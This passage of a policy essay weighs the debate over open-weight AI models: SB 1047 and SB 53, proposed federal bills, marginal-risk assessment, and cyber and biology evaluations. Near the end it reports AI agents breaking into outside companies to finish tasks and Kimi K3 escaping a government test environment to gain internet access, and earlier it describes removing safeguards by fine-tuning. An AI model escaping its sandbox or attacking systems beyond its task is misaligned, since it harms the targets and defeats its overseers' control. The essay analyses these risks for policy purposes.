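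Most modifications are far cheaper. Someone might spend a few thousand dollars removing the model's refusals and use the result to attack a power grid. The bill's final text oddly counts a fine-tuned copy as a "covered model derivative" only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so on a literal reading this copy would not be a derivative. Meta would still have been answerable for it to some extent, because the bill required developers to test for the risks of later modifications, expressly including the removal of safeguards, and covered harm that the original model had "materially enabled".

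The attorney general could therefore have argued that Meta published the model without reasonable care. Meta could have replied that, in its tests, a version without safeguards gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. A proprietary developer could also have pointed to its filters and monitoring, but Meta would not have had that defence for downloaded copies.

### Would it have killed open-source AI?

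On 12 July 2024, LeCun posted that SB 1047 would "essentially kill open source AI" (reproduced in Hetzner 2024, *Elon Musk backs California’s AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*). He was recommending an argument by Ng, who complained in *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* that the bill's requirements were unclear. LeCun also warned that "Meta will be fine, but AI start-ups will just die", reasoning that start-ups depend on open models and that companies like Meta would stop publishing them for fear of liability.

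Wiener called the bill "light-touch" and said he had never meant the shutdown rule to apply to open models. He amended the text to make that clear. Lovely (2024), in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, pointed out that the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more computing power than any known model at the time. He argued that a start-up able to train such a model could afford to test it. This addresses the fear that the rules would apply to start-ups directly, but LeCun was worried about the companies that supply their models.

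Bengio (2024) came closer to LeCun's point in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, an opinion piece that Wiener's office helped to place. He wrote that the shutdown exception existed to let open-source developers comply, but that compliance would not be "a trivial box-checking exercise" for open models much more advanced than those of 2024. He thought this was right because nobody can take back a released model, and he wanted a democratic process to weigh the risks against the benefits.

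LeCun was right that the bill would have burdened open releases more than proprietary ones, and it might have stopped some open releases of the most capable models. But "kill" was a great exaggeration. Start-ups would have kept the Llama models they already had, and the bill would have imposed no duties for models below the threshold. By the same formula, the base model for DeepSeek's R1, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens of training data, took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train, or 3% of the threshold. Muse Spark Open, with 42 billion active parameters, would have needed about 400 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, not counting any later reinforcement learning. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but not the $100 million minimum.

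LeCun still opposed the bill after it was amended. On 9 September more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies urged the governor to sign it, and Hinton endorsed their letter. According to VentureBeat, LeCun replied the next day that many supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do, which he attributed to inexperience and "wild overestimates of their employer's lead". Hinton was hardly inexperienced, and he had left Google by then. LeCun's prediction that progress would be slow also looks wrong now. Within two years, AI agents were breaking into another company's systems without a person directing each step.

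### The veto and SB 53

The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the Wikipedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out models by cost and size. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

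The second objection is close to LeCun's rule about applications. The first conflicts with his defense of open models, since a law that also covered small models would apply to many more open ones. Newsom did not mention open source. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting and rejected the view that there was no problem to solve.

Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law that Wiener also wrote. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model at release and tell the state about serious incidents. The law also protects whistleblowers, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. It omits SB 1047's shutdown requirement, annual audits and general duty of reasonable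 care, so it does not make developers liable for whatever others do with published weights. Meta released Muse Spark Open more than nine months after SB 53 took effect.

### Washington in 2026

In June 2026 the federal government went further than California in one respect by barring foreigners from using Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable and Mythos 5. LeCun condemned the decision at the VivaTech fair, likening it to a ban on the printing press. "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no," he said, as Kitson reported. He thought the ban would have little effect in the end.

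LeCun was defending access to Anthropic's products even though he accuses the company of wanting to restrict access, which suggests that he holds the principle sincerely. Government control also hurt Anthropic, which lost foreign customers. The ban was enforceable only because Anthropic had not released the weights.

Members of Congress have since proposed broader powers. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals, none of them law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Blocking an open-weight model is useful only before it is published, so the regulator would need to see the model before then.

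Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would guarantee this by requiring approval before the release of an advanced model. That is licensing, much as Altman and the two senators proposed it in 2023, and it would face the same difficulty of judging in advance a release that nobody can undo. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so its effect on open weights would depend mostly on how the regulator used its power to block. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Its effect on open weights would depend largely on whether developers were also liable for copies that others had modified, a question SB 1047's drafters never settled cleanly.

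## The critics' case and the evidence on misuse

The bills in Congress respond to the fear that someone will use a published model to do serious harm and its maker will be unable to stop them. LeCun considers this fear overblown. Amodei described the problem to a Senate subcommittee in July 2023. According to Faisal, Amodei warned that once a company has released a model's weights, it can neither monitor how people use the model nor take it back. A video of that testimony prompted LeCun's November 2026 post about Amodei's motives.

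Critics add that anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards, so the publisher of an open model can correct a mistake only in the next version. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that in late November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep pace. An open developer could also pause new releases, but its earlier models would stay in circulation.

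Hinton has compared publishing the weights of large models to selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, an American electronics chain. He argues that training a large model costs too much for most criminals, but fine-tuning a published one is cheap. The comparison leaves out the benefits of open models, which, unlike nuclear weapons, have everyday uses such as translating letters and fixing programs.

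Fortune (2025) reported that Bengio considers even a 1% chance of extinction or the destruction of democracy unacceptable, because either would be such a disaster. He was talking about AI in general, and his standard gives no clear answer on open weights. LeCun thinks that concentrated control of AI also threatens democracy, and if there is even a 1% chance that he is right, such control is unacceptable by the same standard. Deciding whether to restrict open weights therefore requires estimating both risks.

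### The letter of July 2026

The dispute escalated when the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one evaluator's tests of front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Moonshot planned to publish the weights on 27 July. Reports followed that US officials were considering restrictions on Chinese models. According to PPC Land, officials had considered such restrictions before, but colleagues who worried about innovation had blocked each plan.

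The technology industry replied on 24 July with Microsoft's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Nvidia and Meta signed it, and Google and OpenAI joined after first holding back. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories as of 2 August.

The signatories concede the critics' main premise, that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that a ban is the wrong response because attackers already use advanced AI and defenders need models of comparable ability. They add that outside researchers can examine an open model for flaws, while a closed one may fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. The signatories also want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". That standard is sensible for a product that its maker can recall, but a developer cannot recall an open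 model after a harm has been demonstrated, because other people already have copies of the weights.

Anthropic did not sign the letter. On 27 July it published *Our position on open-weights models*, the post in which Amodei denied wanting a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wrote that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop attackers, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He proposed instead that all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, undergo mandatory tests before release for cyber, biological and alignment risks (alignment being whether a model's behaviour matches its developers' intentions). He also wanted tighter controls on chip sales to China and action against industrial-scale distillation, which is training one model on another's output. The letter's signatories defend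 distillation as a common technique, but they and Amodei agree that targeted legal measures should deal with abuses.

Amodei admits that the tests would have to be global, and include China, to be effective. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible because China would also be at risk. Without that cooperation, an American rule could delay Muse Spark Open but not Kimi K3, the stronger model.

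### Attackers and defenders

Amodei agrees with the signatories that open weights widen access and strengthen competition, but not that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more.

The signatories' argument is strongest for software. Attackers and defenders look for the same flaws, and once a defender finds one, a programmer can write a fix and send it to every user. Open models are especially useful to defenders who cannot send private code to an outside company, or whom a government has cut off from a company's models, as the US government did to foreign users of Fable and Mythos 5.

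Defenders who can buy access to proprietary models, though, already have stronger models than any open one. The developer can also give them a new model before selling it to everyone else, whereas publishing the weights gives it to attackers and defenders on the same day. Defenders therefore benefit from the time open models take to catch up. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months* relays a warning from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, that this time is getting shorter.

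Biology is the harder case for the signatories. Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials. He argues that defence would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines. A defender with the same model might design a vaccine sooner, but would still have to test it, manufacture it and get it to people. The attacker's advantage in speed looks real if models can give that much help, but nobody has publicly shown that they can.

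Amodei wants to settle such questions by testing models before release. Testing can settle them only in part, because it can measure what a model can do but not whether hospitals and software companies will use that ability faster than criminals do.

### Marginal risk

Much of what a model can tell an attacker is already in libraries and on the web, so both sides need to compare a release with what existing tools already allow. The additional harm that the release makes possible is its marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, sets out a method for assessing it. An assessor names a specific threat, establishes how dangerous it already is and how well existing defences cope, and then asks what the open model adds and how hard the added risk would be to defend against. The paper applied this method to earlier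 studies of misuse and found too little evidence to say how large the marginal risk was. That finding weakened confident claims of danger in 2024, but it did not show that open models were safe.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration reached a similar position in July 2024. It advised the government not to restrict open weights for now, but to collect evidence and prepare to act if the risks grew. The models it considered were far weaker than those of 2026.

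A 2026 comparison shows how the method works. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) then tested it on hard hacking puzzles. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model solved 39.3% of them. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an earlier open model, solved about 32%, which CAISI estimated from a sample of the puzzles. OpenAI's proprietary GPT-5.5 solved 70.5% with its external filters switched off for the test.

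The release of GLM-5.2 gave criminals already using DeepSeek's model a tool that scored about seven percentage points higher on the puzzles, but it added nothing for those who could use GPT-5.5 for crime. The marginal risk therefore depends on how well OpenAI's filters, monitoring and account bans work, which a puzzle score cannot measure.

The method also has a weakness when companies release models often. Each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next, so each release may add only a little risk while the total risk grows a great deal. A regulator that approved each small increase could end up with a freely available model that it would never have approved all at once.

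In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes under the People's Liberation Army, had adapted a 13-billion-parameter Llama model into a tool for military intelligence. Meta's use policy prohibited this, but Meta could not prevent it. The model was small and already dated, however, and Chinese companies were soon publishing better ones. The case supports the critics' argument that developers cannot enforce use policies on open-weight models, but it provides little evidence about how much risk Llama's release added.

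Known incidents are a poor guide to how often people misuse open models. Anthropic detected the cyberattack it reported in November 2025 because the attackers were using its service, where it could watch them. If they had run an open model on their own machines, no developer would have seen the attack.

### How far open models trail

The lag between open and proprietary models is one of the better-measured quantities in the dispute. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro level with proprietary models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag was six to ten months. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 are similar. The model matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older, in hacking ability and GPT-5.2, which was about six months older, in overall ability. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged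 by about eight months overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, if the best open models were four months behind the best proprietary ones, the proprietary models could handle tasks about 1.8 times as long (2^(4/4.7)). With a seven-month lag, the tasks could be about 2.8 times as long (2^(7/4.7)).

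Kimi K3 is stronger than GLM-5.2, but it did much worse at hacking than its general rankings suggested. AISI and CAISI tested it together in July, and CAISI (2026) says it performed significantly below the most recent leading models. Its overall score was 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models (Shen, 2026).

The evaluators also tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. On average it reached step 17, while the most capable US models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. In earlier tests, GPT-5.5 had done so in three of ten attempts and another proprietary model in six, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

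One success in ten is still alarming, because someone running the model privately can keep trying. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting the attacks. Moonshot has since published the weights. With 2.8 trillion parameters, the model is far too big for an ordinary home computer, but a criminal group could rent the hardware.

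The security company Irregular found the same trend with a different set of long hacking tasks. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that every model publicly evaluated on them scored zero at the end of 2025. Proprietary models solved their first tasks in early 2026, and Kimi K3 solved its first a few months later.

These tests support the claim that open models can now carry out some attacks on small, weakly defended networks when given initial access. They do not show how the models would perform against a company whose security staff are watching, and AISI says its evidence does not cover defended business systems. The results may slightly understate the open models' abilities, since AISI did not tune its setup to get their best performance.

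### Biology and built-in safeguards

In 2023 Amodei also told the senators that within two or three years, AI might be able to supply the missing pieces of knowledge for a large-scale biological attack. Part of that forecast has held up. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models first matched its experts on open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024 and later beat them by up to 60%. It also found that models outperform experts with doctorates at writing laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment has failed.

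Troubleshooting matters here because it is part of the practical knowledge that a written recipe leaves out. But advising on an experiment is easier than doing it, and AISI's comparison with experts does not show that a beginner could make a pathogen with a model's help. The leading models in such tests are usually proprietary. Open models trail them by four to eight months in general ability, so some have probably matched those results since then.

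There is less evidence on how open models respond to questions about dangerous biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the US models tested, but CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. It also left the model's refusal training in place, so the results are a minimum for what a determined user could get.

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. The fine-tuned model was still weaker than OpenAI's proprietary model o3, and in biology it was only slightly better than existing open models. A marginal-risk assessment needs this kind of evidence, although here it comes from the company that wanted to publish the weights.

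The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review that Bengio chaired, accepts that open models greatly benefit research and people with few resources. It also lists the critics' three concerns: nobody can recall the models once they are released, their safeguards are easier to remove, and people can use them without being monitored. According to the review, several companies added safeguards to new proprietary models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Some of those safeguards were filters outside the model, so they would not protect a published copy.

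Researchers are therefore trying to build safeguards for open models that still work after release. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed texts about dangerous biology from the training data so that their 6.9-billion-parameter models never learned the material. The models resisted attempts to teach it to them by fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens, and they lost no measurable ability in other subjects. The protection was far more durable than refusal training. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so a user with the right documents or a search tool could get around part of the protection.

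The experiment also used models less than a hundredth the size of Muse Spark Open. A larger model might infer some of the removed material from the general biology that remained. Filtering is also poorly suited to preventing hacking, since finding a flaw in a program takes largely the same knowledge as fixing it. Amodei also mentions modular training, which Anthropic has studied with the company AE Studio, and calls such methods promising.

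### LeCun's replies

LeCun thinks critics overrate both the danger of AI and its abilities. AI tools are powerful but "still not very good at reasoning", he said in Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), and researchers have long predicted human-level AI too soon. He thinks that outside coding and mathematics, language models mostly store and repeat what people have already written.

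Even if he is right about that, the danger remains. Hacking is mostly coding, so it falls under his own exception. In biology, a model that only repeated published knowledge could still be dangerous if it selected, ordered and explained the relevant parts for someone who could not have found them alone.

He made a more technical criticism in an April 2026 talk reported by Brown University (2026). He said that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the outcome of their actions, and called this "a very bad way to produce an action". This may be why agents struggle with physical tasks. On a computer, however, an agent can often make up for poor foresight by trial and error, and Irregular saw Kimi K3 recover from failed approaches this way over long sessions. If agents do act without foreseeing the consequences, that is a reason to be careful about who runs them and with what access.

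LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about the Hugging Face break-in and the other rogue-agent incidents of 2026. He called them "totally preventable" and blamed the test environments, saying, "Those agents are doing exactly what they’ve been asked to do." Better isolation would probably have prevented the break-ins, but it would not have changed the agents' disposition to attack a real company to finish a task.

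The reported break-ins at outside companies involved proprietary models, so keeping weights private did not prevent them. This supports the signatories' point that closed models are not safe by default. But open models have had a similar problem. *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 got out of a British government test environment. *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* (Moon, 2026) reports that it found loopholes that gave it internet access.

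LeCun's explanation also creates a problem for his own position. If safety depends on how well people build the environment around an agent, only a few companies have to do this well for a proprietary model, and OpenAI failed despite having far more money and expertise than most. Everyone who downloads an open model has to do it well, and some of them will not want to.
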